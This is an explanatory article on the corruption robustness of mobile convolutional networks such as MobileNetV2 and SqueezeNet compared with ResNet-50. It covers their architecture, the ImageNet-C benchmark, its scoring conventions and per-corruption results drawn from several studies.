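# How mobile convolutional networks lose accuracy on corrupted images, and why larger models lose less

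## Mobile networks, image corruptions and how robustness is scored

A convolutional neural network recognizes images by passing them through a stack of layers, each a bank of small learned filters. Mobile networks are convolutional networks designed with few learned weights (parameters) and little arithmetic per image, so that they can run on a phone, a camera or a single-board computer. MobileNetV2, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a widely used example. Like other image classifiers, mobile networks make more mistakes when noise, blur, snow, fog or heavy compression degrades the image. This ordinary damage is called corruption. It differs from an adversarial attack, in which someone computes a change to the image to fool a particular network.

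Even large networks lose much of their accuracy on corrupted images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites a rise in the error rate of modern classifiers from 22% on ordinary test photographs to 64% on corrupted versions. Mobile networks usually do worse than larger ones, and there are several possible explanations: they are less accurate to begin with, they have fewer parameters, their layers work differently, and engineers often compress them further before deployment. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how mobile networks reduce computation. It also requires understanding how researchers score robustness, because the usual scores can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

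*A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives four reasons to run a neural network on the device itself: fast and predictable response, operation without a network connection, no bandwidth bill for continuous video, and privacy. The survey still includes MobileNetV2 among its benchmark models, alongside ResNet-50, the 2015 network that researchers often use as the larger comparison.

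### What a convolution costs

The network's input is an image, stored as a grid of pixels with red, green and blue channels. Each layer turns one grid into another, usually with many more channels, and each channel records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. To produce one output value, a standard 3×3 convolution takes a 3×3 patch of the input, multiplies every number in it, across all channels, by a learned weight, and adds up the products. It then moves along by one position and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Each output channel has its own set of weights. Computation is measured in multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition.

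Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, the paper that introduced the first MobileNet, write the cost as a product. For a square grid F positions on a side, with M input channels, N output channels and a filter K positions wide, a standard convolution needs

K² × M × N × F² multiply-adds.

The expensive part is M × N × K²: every output channel applies a full spatial filter to every input channel. A depthwise separable convolution breaks that link by splitting the layer in two. First, a depthwise convolution applies a single K×K filter to each channel separately, with no mixing between channels. Then a 1×1 convolution, also called a pointwise convolution, mixes the channels at each position without looking at neighboring positions. The two costs add:

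(K² × M × F²) + (M × N × F²) multiply-adds.

Dividing the second expression by the first gives 1/N + 1/K². With 3×3 filters and a few hundred output channels, 1/N is close to zero, so the separable version needs a little more than a ninth of the computation of the standard one.

Howard and colleagues calculate the savings for a layer in the middle of their network, with a 14×14 grid and 512 channels in and out. The standard convolution needs 9 × 512 × 512 × 196, or 462 million, multiply-adds. In the separable version, the depthwise step needs 9 × 512 × 196, about 0.9 million, and the pointwise step needs 512 × 512 × 196, about 51.4 million. The total is 52.3 million, so the standard convolution needs 8.8 times as many. The number of weights falls from 2.36 million to 0.27 million.

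In the first MobileNet, the 1×1 convolutions that mix channels account for 95% of the multiply-adds. Depthwise filters account for 3%, and hold only about 1% of the parameters. Apart from the first layer, which is a standard convolution, only the depthwise filters combine information from neighboring pixels. Experiments are needed to show whether so little spatial filtering makes a network more fragile under noise or blur. On clean images, the loss in accuracy is small. Howard and colleagues' separable network reached 70.6% accuracy with 569 million multiply-adds and 4.2 million parameters, while the same network built with standard convolutions reached 71.7% with 4,866 million and 29.3 million.

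### MobileNetV2's building block

MobileNetV2 keeps the separable convolution but rearranges the layers around it, departing from the design of the residual network, ResNet. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers to a plain network could raise its error even on the training images. They addressed this with shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output so that the layers in between only have to learn a correction. In the first stage of ResNet-50, each block reduces its input to 64 channels with a 1×1 convolution, applies a standard 3×3 convolution, and expands the result to 256 channels with another 1×1 convolution. The block is wide at the ends and narrow in the middle, and the shortcut connects the wide ends.

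Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *MobileNetV2*, turned this inside out and called the result an inverted residual. The block is narrow at the ends and wide in the middle, and the shortcut joins the narrow ends. Take a block with 64 channels in and out on a 14×14 grid, one of the sizes in the actual network:

1. A 1×1 convolution expands the 64 channels to 384, six times as many.
2. A 3×3 depthwise convolution filters each of the 384 channels separately.
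3. A 1×1 convolution projects the 384 channels back down to 64.
4. The shortcut adds the block's original input to the result.

Sandler and colleagues give the number of multiply-adds as h × w × t × d₁ × (d₁ + k² + d₂), where h and w are the height and width of the grid, d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of input and output channels, t is the expansion factor and k×k is the filter size. Here that comes to 14 × 14 × 6 × 64 × (64 + 9 + 64), or 10.3 million. A standard 3×3 convolution across the 384 middle channels would take 260 million by itself, so the wide middle is practical only because the spatial filtering there is depthwise.

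The last 1×1 convolution is also unusual in that no activation function follows it. Most layers pass their output through a simple nonlinear function, without which a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear operation. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. This destroys information, because inputs that differed in a channel may become identical. In a wide layer other channels can still carry the difference, but in a narrow one there may be none that do. Sandler and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional spiral, which they map at random into a space of two or more dimensions, pass through ReLU and map back. When the space has two or three dimensions, parts of the spiral collapse onto each other. With 15 to 30, the information survives, though the shape becomes highly distorted. They therefore left the narrow layers linear, which gives the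 "linear bottleneck" its name, and report that putting a nonlinearity back lowers accuracy by several percent.

The block uses the ReLU6 activation, which is ReLU with values capped at six. Sandler and colleagues chose it for its "robustness" in low-precision arithmetic, meaning tolerance of rounding errors, not of noisy photographs. Batch normalization follows every layer and rescales each channel using statistics from the training images.

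Like the first MobileNet, MobileNetV2 has a width multiplier, which scales the number of channels in every layer by the same factor. Computation and parameters fall roughly with the square of the multiplier, because the largest term in each is proportional to the product of two channel counts. At a multiplier of 0.75, the layer above needs 29.6 million multiply-adds instead of 52.3 million. Accuracy falls slowly at first, then quickly. For the first MobileNet, Howard and colleagues report 70.6% at full width, 68.4% at 0.75, 63.7% at 0.5 and 50.6% at 0.25. For MobileNetV2, Sandler and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.35 to 1.4. They did not apply multipliers below one to the last convolutional layer, which helped the smallest models. The multiplier is useful for research as well as engineering because it changes a network's size without changing the design of its blocks.

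### MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 in numbers

PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* gives directly comparable accuracy figures on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation. Accuracy here means top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of trained weights for each of the two networks. The table includes AlexNet, from 2012, because it is the reference model for the most common robustness score.

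| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds | Clean accuracy, older weights | Clean accuracy, newer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 0.30 billion | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 4.09 billion | 76.1% | 80.9% |
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 0.71 billion | 56.5% | none |

PyTorch labels its compute column "GFLOPS", which some authors use for multiplications and additions counted separately. *ResRep* (2020), a paper on removing filters from trained networks, counts multiply-adds and reports the same 4.09 billion for the same ResNet-50, so PyTorch's column also holds multiply-adds. The original papers give slightly different figures from PyTorch's. Sandler and colleagues report 3.4 million parameters, 300 million multiply-adds and 72.0% accuracy for MobileNetV2, and He and colleagues count 3.8 billion multiply-adds for ResNet-50.

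ResNet-50 has about seven times the parameters of MobileNetV2 and needs nearly fourteen times the arithmetic. Its lead in clean accuracy is 4.3 percentage points with the older weights and 8.7 with the newer ones, which add almost five points to ResNet-50 but only 0.3 to MobileNetV2. A robustness study that names the architectures but not the weights therefore leaves out important information. Parameter count is also a poor guide to accuracy across designs of different ages. AlexNet has more than seventeen times MobileNetV2's parameters but is 15 points less accurate.

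How much a mobile network saves in practice also depends on the resource measured and the device. In the figures that Le and colleagues collected, MobileNetV2 takes 13.6 MB of storage and ResNet-50 takes 102 MB, but their peak working memory is nearly equal, at 6.8 and 7.2 MB. On Nvidia's Jetson Nano board, MobileNetV2 classifies an image in 12.1 milliseconds and ResNet-50 in 28.5, a factor of 2.4. On Google's Coral USB accelerator, the times are 3.0 and 42.2 milliseconds, a factor of 14.

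### ImageNet-C and its smaller relatives

Most research on corruption uses ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The paper defines corruption robustness as a network's average accuracy over corruptions that occur at random. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy, measured after the most damaging small change an attacker can find. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

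ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation images after software has damaged them in fifteen ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a color version of salt-and-pepper specks.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom, which occurs when the camera moves quickly toward an object.
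- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the damage as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", so an average over severities combines images whose damage a person would barely notice with images a person would struggle to read. Where they could, they also varied the damage within each severity, so that each image has different fog, for example. They saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

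The benchmark is for testing only. Researchers may train on ImageNet, on other data, and with distortions from outside the benchmark, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the fifteen corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They discourage it because networks tend to learn the specific corruptions they train on. Earlier experiments had shown that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur did not necessarily handle another, so a good score after training on the benchmark's corruptions would overstate how well the network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. For tuning, the benchmark supplies four additional corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and color saturation.

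CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are smaller versions for quicker experiments. They apply the same treatment to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 10,000 images of 32×32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Hendrycks and Dietterich's data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), has one file per corruption, containing the whole test set at severity 1, then at severity 2, and so on up to 5. The dataset description in rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C* lists 19 corruption types and 950,000 images, which includes the four extra corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues average over only the main fifteen, so the "average error on CIFAR-10-C" in two papers can cover different sets of images.

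### From error rates to scores

Two scores use only the network's own results. Accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, in percentage points, where corrupted accuracy is the average over all corruption types and severities. Retention is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. A network that falls from 80% to 40% and one that falls from 60% to 30% both have a retention of 50%, but the first has a drop of 40 points and the second a drop of 30.

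Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to correct for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, averaged over severities. They therefore divide a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. Write E(s,c) for the network's error at severity s of corruption c, and A(s,c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

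CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)],

which authors multiply by 100. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages the fifteen corruption errors. Lower is better, AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a network can score above 100.

On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's mean error across the five severities is 88.6%. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, meaning its mean error is 80% of AlexNet's, or about 70.9%. Reading the 80 as an error rate would overstate ResNet-50's error by about nine points.

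A low corruption error can come from tolerance of noise or simply from being a better classifier on all images. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which applies the same ratio to the rise in error over clean images:

Relative CE(c) = {[E(1,c) − E(clean)] + … + [E(5,c) − E(clean)]} / {[A(1,c) − A(clean)] + … + [A(5,c) − A(clean)]}.

Clean error is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1. The ratio of these increases is 1.04, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 104. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but its error rises slightly more. (The formula in the original paper has no inner brackets, so a programmer could subtract the clean error only once from the five-term sum, which would give 83 instead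 of the published 104.) The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption errors over the fifteen corruptions.

ResNet-50's mean error across the fifteen corruptions is about 61%, compared with 78.9% for AlexNet. The ResNet-50 figure comes from the same published data, by multiplying each of its corruption errors by AlexNet's mean error on that corruption and averaging the products.

| Score | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Better network |
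|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% | ResNet-50 |
| Corrupted accuracy | 21.1% | 39.0% | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy drop | 35.4 points | 37.1 points | AlexNet |
| Retention | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 | ResNet-50 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 | AlexNet |

All of these rows are valid, but they suit different purposes. Corrupted accuracy and mCE are the useful measures for choosing a network for a camera that has to work in fog, and ResNet-50 is much better on both. The decline in accuracy is more relevant to whether a design has become more tolerant of damage, but it is limited by clean accuracy. AlexNet, for example, cannot lose more than the 56.5 points it starts with. MobileNetV2 also has lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50, so the same problem affects their comparison to a lesser degree. Accuracy drop tends to make MobileNetV2 look more robust than it is, while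 mCE tends to include mistakes it would make even on clean images. Effective robustness is meant to correct for clean accuracy by measuring how far a network's corrupted accuracy lies above or below the level its clean accuracy predicts.

Dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to the corruptions AlexNet handles well. One extra point of error on brightness raises the corruption error for brightness by 1.8, because AlexNet's error there is low, while one extra point on impulse noise raises that corruption error by only 1.1. The weights differ more in the relative version, which divides by the rise in AlexNet's error. That rise is 13.0 points for brightness, 17.2 for JPEG compression and 48.8 for impulse noise, so one extra point counts for 7.7, 5.8 and 2.0 respectively. A network that is particularly weak on one of the milder corruptions can therefore have a poor relative mCE even if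 it handles the severe ones about as well as other networks. ResNet-50 has relative corruption errors of 146 for elastic stretching and 132 for JPEG compression, compared with 79 for fog.

### Why mCE values from different papers often do not compare

Readers can't interpret an mCE without knowing its reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that "any baseline will do", including an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the score is the average error. ResNet-50 would score about 61 with that baseline. It scores 76.7 with AlexNet as the reference, and would score 100 with itself as the reference. All three numbers would be labelled "mCE", although they describe the same network on the same images.

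Scoring conventions can change within a single paper. Hendrycks and colleagues report a plain average error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, but an AlexNet-normalized mCE on ImageNet-C. A score of 27.5 for a network with standard training on CIFAR-10-C means that it misclassifies 27.5% of the corrupted images. A score of 76.7 on ImageNet-C doesn't mean that a network misclassifies 76.7% of them, because the score is relative to AlexNet's error.

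Scores can still be hard to compare when papers agree on the reference model. The notes that accompany the benchmark's code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, list an ordinary ResNet-50 at an mCE of 76.7 but mention that another paper's ResNet-50 scored 80.6. That paper's training method is listed at 74.3, an improvement of 2.4 points over the first baseline but 6.3 over the paper's own. The notes state a strong preference for testing on the stored JPEG files rather than generating the corruptions in memory, so that everyone evaluates on identical images. Differences in preprocessing also make scores vary. PyTorch warns that the correct resizing and scaling differ between models, even between two sets of weights for one model, and that the wrong choice can lower accuracy.

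If a paper reports both the normalized error on each corruption and the reference model's errors, a reader can multiply the two to recover the raw error, as in the Gaussian noise example. The raw errors cannot be recovered from the mCE alone, because it averages fifteen ratios with different denominators. The safest comparisons between a mobile network and a larger one come from a single study that ran both on the same files with the same code.

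## How much accuracy mobile networks lose, by type of corruption

MobileNetV2 correctly classifies 73% of clean photographs, and ResNet-50 77%. On the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C, their accuracy falls to about 33% and about 40%. Both lose around half of their accuracy, and the gap between them grows from four percentage points to seven.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured these figures in *RobustMQ* as the baseline for a study of quantization, which stores a network's numbers as low-precision integers. They tested four networks in their original 32-bit form on all fifteen corruptions at all five severities. Besides the two above, they tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from the same family as ResNet-50 with about three times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, and RegNetX-600M, an efficient network found by an automated search over designs. RegNetX uses group convolutions,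 which split the channels into groups and filter each group separately. Depthwise convolutions go further and filter each channel separately.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Accuracy drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.6% | 33.2% | 39.4 points | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.1% | 32.8% | 38.3 points | 46% |
| RegNetX-600M | 73.6% | 35.5% | 38.1 points | 48% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 40.4% | 36.3 points | 53% |

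MobileNetV2 has the largest drop in accuracy of the four networks, but only slightly larger than ResNet-18's. It is 1.6 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images and 0.4 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Xiao and colleagues rank the designs in the order ResNet, RegNetX, MobileNetV2, which is right only if "ResNet" means ResNet-50, because ResNet-18 is less accurate on corrupted images than both RegNetX and MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2 is clearly less robust than ResNet-50 but almost as robust as ResNet-18.

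These results are for one trained copy of each network, but the two ResNets can be checked against Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests from four years earlier. Converted to accuracy, the earlier scores are 33.1% for ResNet-18 and 39.0% for ResNet-50, within a point and a half of the later figures. The two studies agree less closely on individual corruptions. ResNet-18 recognizes about 16% of images with impulse noise in the earlier study and 20% in the later one. A difference of three or four points on a single corruption can therefore come from the training run or the preprocessing, so it is weak evidence about the network's design. The seven-point overall gap between MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 is larger than the disagreement between the two studies.

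Xiao and colleagues also measured how often predictions change between frames on ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short image sequences in which the picture changes slightly from frame to frame. MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 again matched, with predictions that changed 9.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for ResNet-50. On a phone or camera that processes video, this means labels flicker more, even where the average accuracy is acceptable.

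### SqueezeNet: better than AlexNet on clean images, worse on corrupted ones

SqueezeNet is an older mobile network, from 2016, designed to match AlexNet's accuracy with about a fiftieth of its parameters. It relies on 1×1 convolutions to save weights and has no depthwise convolutions. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that SqueezeNet does slightly better than AlexNet on clean images, with an error of 41.8% against 43.5%, but worse on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 104.4 against 100.

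The table converts the corruption errors in that average back to accuracies, using AlexNet's error rate on each corruption. The published corruption errors are rounded to whole numbers, so each accuracy could be off by up to half a point.

| Corruption | SqueezeNet corruption error | SqueezeNet accuracy | AlexNet accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | 58.2% | 56.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% |
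| Gaussian noise | 107 | 5.2% | 11.4% | 22.9% | 29.1% |
| Shot noise | 106 | 5.2% | 10.6% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Impulse noise | 105 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 16.0% | 23.4% |
| Defocus blur | 100 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 31.1% | 38.5% |
| Glass blur | 103 | 14.9% | 17.4% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| Motion blur | 101 | 20.6% | 21.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Zoom blur | 100 | 20.2% | 20.2% | 29.0% | 36.2% |
| Snow | 101 | 12.4% | 13.3% | 25.4% | 32.4% |
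| Frost | 103 | 14.8% | 17.3% | 30.5% | 38.0% |
| Fog | 97 | 20.6% | 18.1% | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Brightness | 97 | 45.2% | 43.5% | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| Contrast | 98 | 16.4% | 14.7% | 33.5% | 39.4% |
| Elastic stretching | 106 | 31.5% | 35.4% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| Pixelation | 109 | 21.7% | 28.2% | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| JPEG compression | 134 | 18.7% | 39.3% | 48.4% | 53.3% |
| Average of the fifteen | 104.4 | 17.9% | 21.1% | 33.1% | 39.0% |

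On corrupted images, SqueezeNet loses 40.3 points and keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet loses 35.4 points and keeps 37%. JPEG compression accounts for a good part of the difference. Without it, SqueezeNet's mean corruption error (mCE) would be about 102, close to AlexNet's 100. JPEG has an even larger effect on the relative scores. SqueezeNet's relative corruption error is 229 for JPEG, and its relative mCE is 117.9.

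ImageNet-C's files are lightly compressed, so a network that is sensitive to compression could also lose a little accuracy on the other fourteen corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich do not estimate this effect.

SqueezeNet is a poor guide to how MobileNetV2 performs. Its accuracy is about fourteen points lower on clean images and about fifteen points lower on corrupted ones. The figures come from two different studies, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. A small network can also match a large one on clean images and still do noticeably worse on particular kinds of corruption, which a designer who checks only clean accuracy would miss.

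### MobileNetV2 on street scenes and small images

Two studies give MobileNetV2's results for each corruption beside ResNet-50's. Neither uses ImageNet-C, and they are of unequal quality.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) compares MobileNetV2 with larger networks on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Kamann and Rother used each network as the "backbone", the part that extracts features from the image, of a segmentation system called DeepLabv3+. They trained each version on 2,975 clean street photographs from the Cityscapes collection and tested it on clean and corrupted versions of 500 others. The comparison is fairly direct because the rest of the system stayed much the same.

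The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels the network labels correctly by the number that either the network or the human annotator assigned to the class, then averages the results over all classes. A perfect score is 100%. Kamann and Rother average over all five severities, except for noise, where they use only the three mildest, so their noise scores are higher than they would be over all five.

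The other study, *Sparsifying and Down-scaling Networks to Increase Robustness to Distortions* (Tarasenko, 2020), uses the small images of CIFAR-10-C. Tarasenko trained MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and VGG16 (a large network of standard convolutions) as baselines for a new design that runs several small networks in parallel. MobileNetV2 came last on all 19 corruptions.

| Corruption | Street scenes (mIoU), MobileNetV2 | Street scenes (mIoU), ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10-C accuracy, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10-C accuracy, ResNet-50 |
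|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 72.0% | 76.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Gaussian noise | 6.4% | 6.5% | 34.8% | 48.0% |
| Shot noise | 6.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Impulse noise | 7.0% | 7.2% | 30.0% | 41.0% |
| Speckle noise | 16.6% | 31.1% | 36.6% | 50.0% |
| Defocus blur | 49.0% | 56.6% | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Glass blur | 45.3% | 47.2% | 38.5% | 52.1% |
| Motion blur | 53.5% | 58.5% | 38.8% | 49.7% |
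| Gaussian blur | 49.1% | 57.7% | 40.2% | 51.5% |
| Snow | 13.7% | 12.0% | 35.5% | 47.4% |
| Frost | 17.3% | 22.8% | 32.5% | 43.7% |
| Fog | 47.4% | 55.9% | 29.1% | 37.1% |
| Spatter | 38.9% | 42.0% | 37.5% | 50.9% |
| Brightness | 51.7% | 58.2% | 37.9% | 49.8% |
| Contrast | 46.7% | 54.7% | 26.7% | 31.3% |
| Saturation | 32.4% | 41.3% | 35.5% | 47.9% |
| JPEG compression | 27.2% | 27.4% | 41.7% | 54.6% |

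On street scenes, MobileNetV2 trails ResNet-50 by 4.6 points on clean images and by 4.9 on average across the 19 corruptions that Kamann and Rother tested. The table omits three of these corruptions because they have no CIFAR-10-C counterpart. Retention is 49% for MobileNetV2 and 53% for ResNet-50. The gap between the models hardly grows here, whereas it nearly doubled on ImageNet-C. Part of the reason may be that heavy noise and snow reduce both segmentation systems' scores to almost zero, which leaves little room for a gap. But even under the blurs, where both systems still work, the gap isn't much larger than on clean images.

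The difference is much bigger in the CIFAR-10-C columns, about eleven points on average, but these results are hard to trust. Tarasenko doesn't report accuracy on clean images, so we can't tell how much of the deficit existed before corruption. It was probably large. MobileNetV2 recognizes only 38% of the images with altered brightness, even though there are just ten classes. It recognizes close to 60% under the same corruption on ImageNet-C, which has a thousand classes. The most likely explanation is that the network never learned the CIFAR-10 task properly.

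Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) later tested the same architecture on these images in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*. They started from networks already trained on ImageNet, enlarged the 32×32 images sevenfold in each direction, and retrained the networks. MobileNetV2 reached 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 88% for ResNet-50 and 72% for VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG16. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 72%, 76% and 56%, in the same order. VGG-19 had the lowest accuracy on both datasets, although the VGG design was easily the best in the 2020 experiment. We can't tell from the results which of the three architectures copes best with corruption, because the study computes mCE with each uncompressed network as its own reference, so every original network scores 100.

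Rankings of networks on small CIFAR images may not hold on photographs of ordinary size, even among networks not designed for mobile use. *ODF-Net* (2026) compares its own design with ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training set) on clean CIFAR images. On CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 scores higher than ResNet-50 under motion blur (46.8% against 43.5%) and snow (48.1% against 44.8%). On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 is ahead on all fifteen corruptions.

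In the 2020 experiment, MobileNetV2 scored lower than ResNet-50 by 13 points on noise, 12 on blur, and between 10 and 11 on both weather and digital corruptions. Tarasenko concluded that networks of standard convolutions are more robust to noise than MobileNetV2, but a gap this close to uniform fits a weaker classifier better than a particular problem with noise. Adding half of the corrupted images to the training set raised both networks' scores and did not change the gap. Under Gaussian noise, MobileNetV2 went from 35% to 60% and ResNet-50 from 48% to 73%.

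### Noise

Noise is the most damaging of the four groups on ImageNet-C for every network in the table above that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. Averaged over the three types of noise, accuracy is 26% for ResNet-50, 20% for ResNet-18, 10% for AlexNet and under 5% for SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet's accuracy is less than half of AlexNet's, but its corruption errors of 105 to 107 make the difference look minor because they compare error rates that are both near 90% or above.

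Impulse noise, the noise that hurt ResNet-18 most, removed a smaller share of MobileNetV2's accuracy. Xiao and colleagues show MobileNetV2's accuracy under each corruption in a chart rather than printing the figures, but their text gives enough information to set an upper limit. Across the six quantized versions of MobileNetV2 that trained successfully, the most harmful corruption was glass blur, which removed 73% of clean accuracy on average. Impulse noise must therefore have removed less than 73%, compared with 75% for ResNet-18 at the same levels of precision. The margin is small and the networks were quantized, so this is not evidence that MobileNetV2 is especially tolerant of noise, but it is evidence against MobileNetV2 being unusually fragile under noise.

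The street-scene results only partly fit this interpretation. MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 both fail under Gaussian and impulse noise, falling to an mIoU of 6% or 7% even at the three milder severities, so differences of a fraction of a point between them are meaningless. Under speckle noise, which varies with each pixel's brightness, MobileNetV2 scores 16.6% and ResNet-50 scores 31.1%, the largest gap between them on any corruption in the study.

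Kamann and Rother thought the usual noise models were too simple, so they built one closer to the noise of a real camera. It adds separate brightness and color noise and makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones. With this noise, MobileNetV2 scores 26.9% and ResNet-50 scores 30.9%, a slightly smaller gap than on clean images. The deeper ResNet-101 scores 39.9%, and Xception-71, the largest Xception backbone they tested, scores 50.2%.

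Xception is a large network made mostly of depthwise separable convolutions, and in the street scenes it was usually the best backbone under noise. *From Code to Field* (2025) reports the opposite for five networks that diagnose disease from photographs of mango leaves. Xception had a lower overall mCE than ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, but its relative corruption error exceeded 130 for several types of noise, with ResNet-101 set at 100, so its error rose over 30% more than ResNet-101's. Both results can be right, because the tasks, the training data and the versions of Xception differ. Neither supports a general rule that separable convolutions fail under noise.

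The most direct report of a mobile network failing under noise is an older paper, *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018). It compared the first MobileNet with VGG16, VGG19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and a capsule network, which groups neurons and routes information between the groups. The researchers used two small datasets of their own, one of 12,000 synthetic images of digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds and one of 6,899 natural images in eight classes. They simulated salt-and-pepper noise by replacing a growing share of the pixels with random black and white ones, which affected MobileNet "badly". The VGG networks resisted Gaussian noise better than the other conventional designs.

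However, Roy and colleagues list 55.7 million trainable parameters for this MobileNet, compared with 26.7 million for their ResNet-50. The original MobileNet has 4.2 million, so most of the weights must have been in layers added for the new task. The result may reflect MobileNet's convolutional layers, the very large classifier on top of them, or the way the two were trained together on a few thousand images. It can't show that having few parameters makes a network sensitive to noise.

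Both mobile and larger networks have very low accuracy under strong noise in the ImageNet-C and street-scene tests. The evidence that mobile networks lose more accuracy than larger ones is one result on SqueezeNet, one on speckle noise in street scenes, and one on an enlarged MobileNet.

### Blur

Among the groups of corruptions, SqueezeNet comes closest to AlexNet on blur, where its corruption errors are between 100 and 103. It is still much less accurate than the ResNets, recognizing 18% of blurred images on average, compared with 35% for ResNet-50.

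Xiao and colleagues found that glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass by shuffling pixels over short distances, was the most harmful of the fifteen corruptions for MobileNetV2. Impulse noise was the most harmful for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and RegNetX-600M, but glass blur hurt ResNet-18 nearly as much. The 32-bit version of ResNet-18 recognizes 19.8% of the images with impulse noise and 21.9% of those with glass blur. When the two networks are compared at the same numerical precision, glass blur removed 73% of MobileNetV2's clean accuracy and 71% of ResNet-18's.

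Larger networks also gain less on glass blur than on any other corruption. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 adds less than two points of accuracy on glass blur, compared with more than seven on defocus blur. ResNet-50's corruption error on glass blur is 89, its worst on the benchmark. Judging by these two networks, a larger network would help little with frosted or dirty glass, despite the extra computation.

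The street scenes show a similar pattern. MobileNetV2 trails ResNet-50 by only 1.9 points under glass blur, less than on clean images, but by 5.0 under motion blur, 7.6 under defocus blur and 8.6 under Gaussian blur. Glass blur lowers MobileNetV2's accuracy more than the other blurs do on ImageNet-C, but it is also the blur where ResNet-50's advantage in segmentation is smallest. The gap is larger under the smoother blurs that an out-of-focus camera produces. Determining whether downsampling or the depthwise filters cause this would require experiments that change one at a time.

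The way blur is simulated affects the measured accuracy loss at least as much as the choice of backbone does. Kamann and Rother used optical design software to calculate the blur that real lenses introduce, which is weak at the center of the image and increases toward the edges. This blur lowered MobileNetV2's mIoU from 72.0% to 70.5% and ResNet-50's from 76.6% to 74.8%, whereas the uniform blurs of the standard benchmark lowered them by 18 to 29 points. Ordinary lens imperfections therefore seem to be a much smaller problem than the benchmark average would suggest, although this does not apply to a camera that is badly out of focus or moving quickly.

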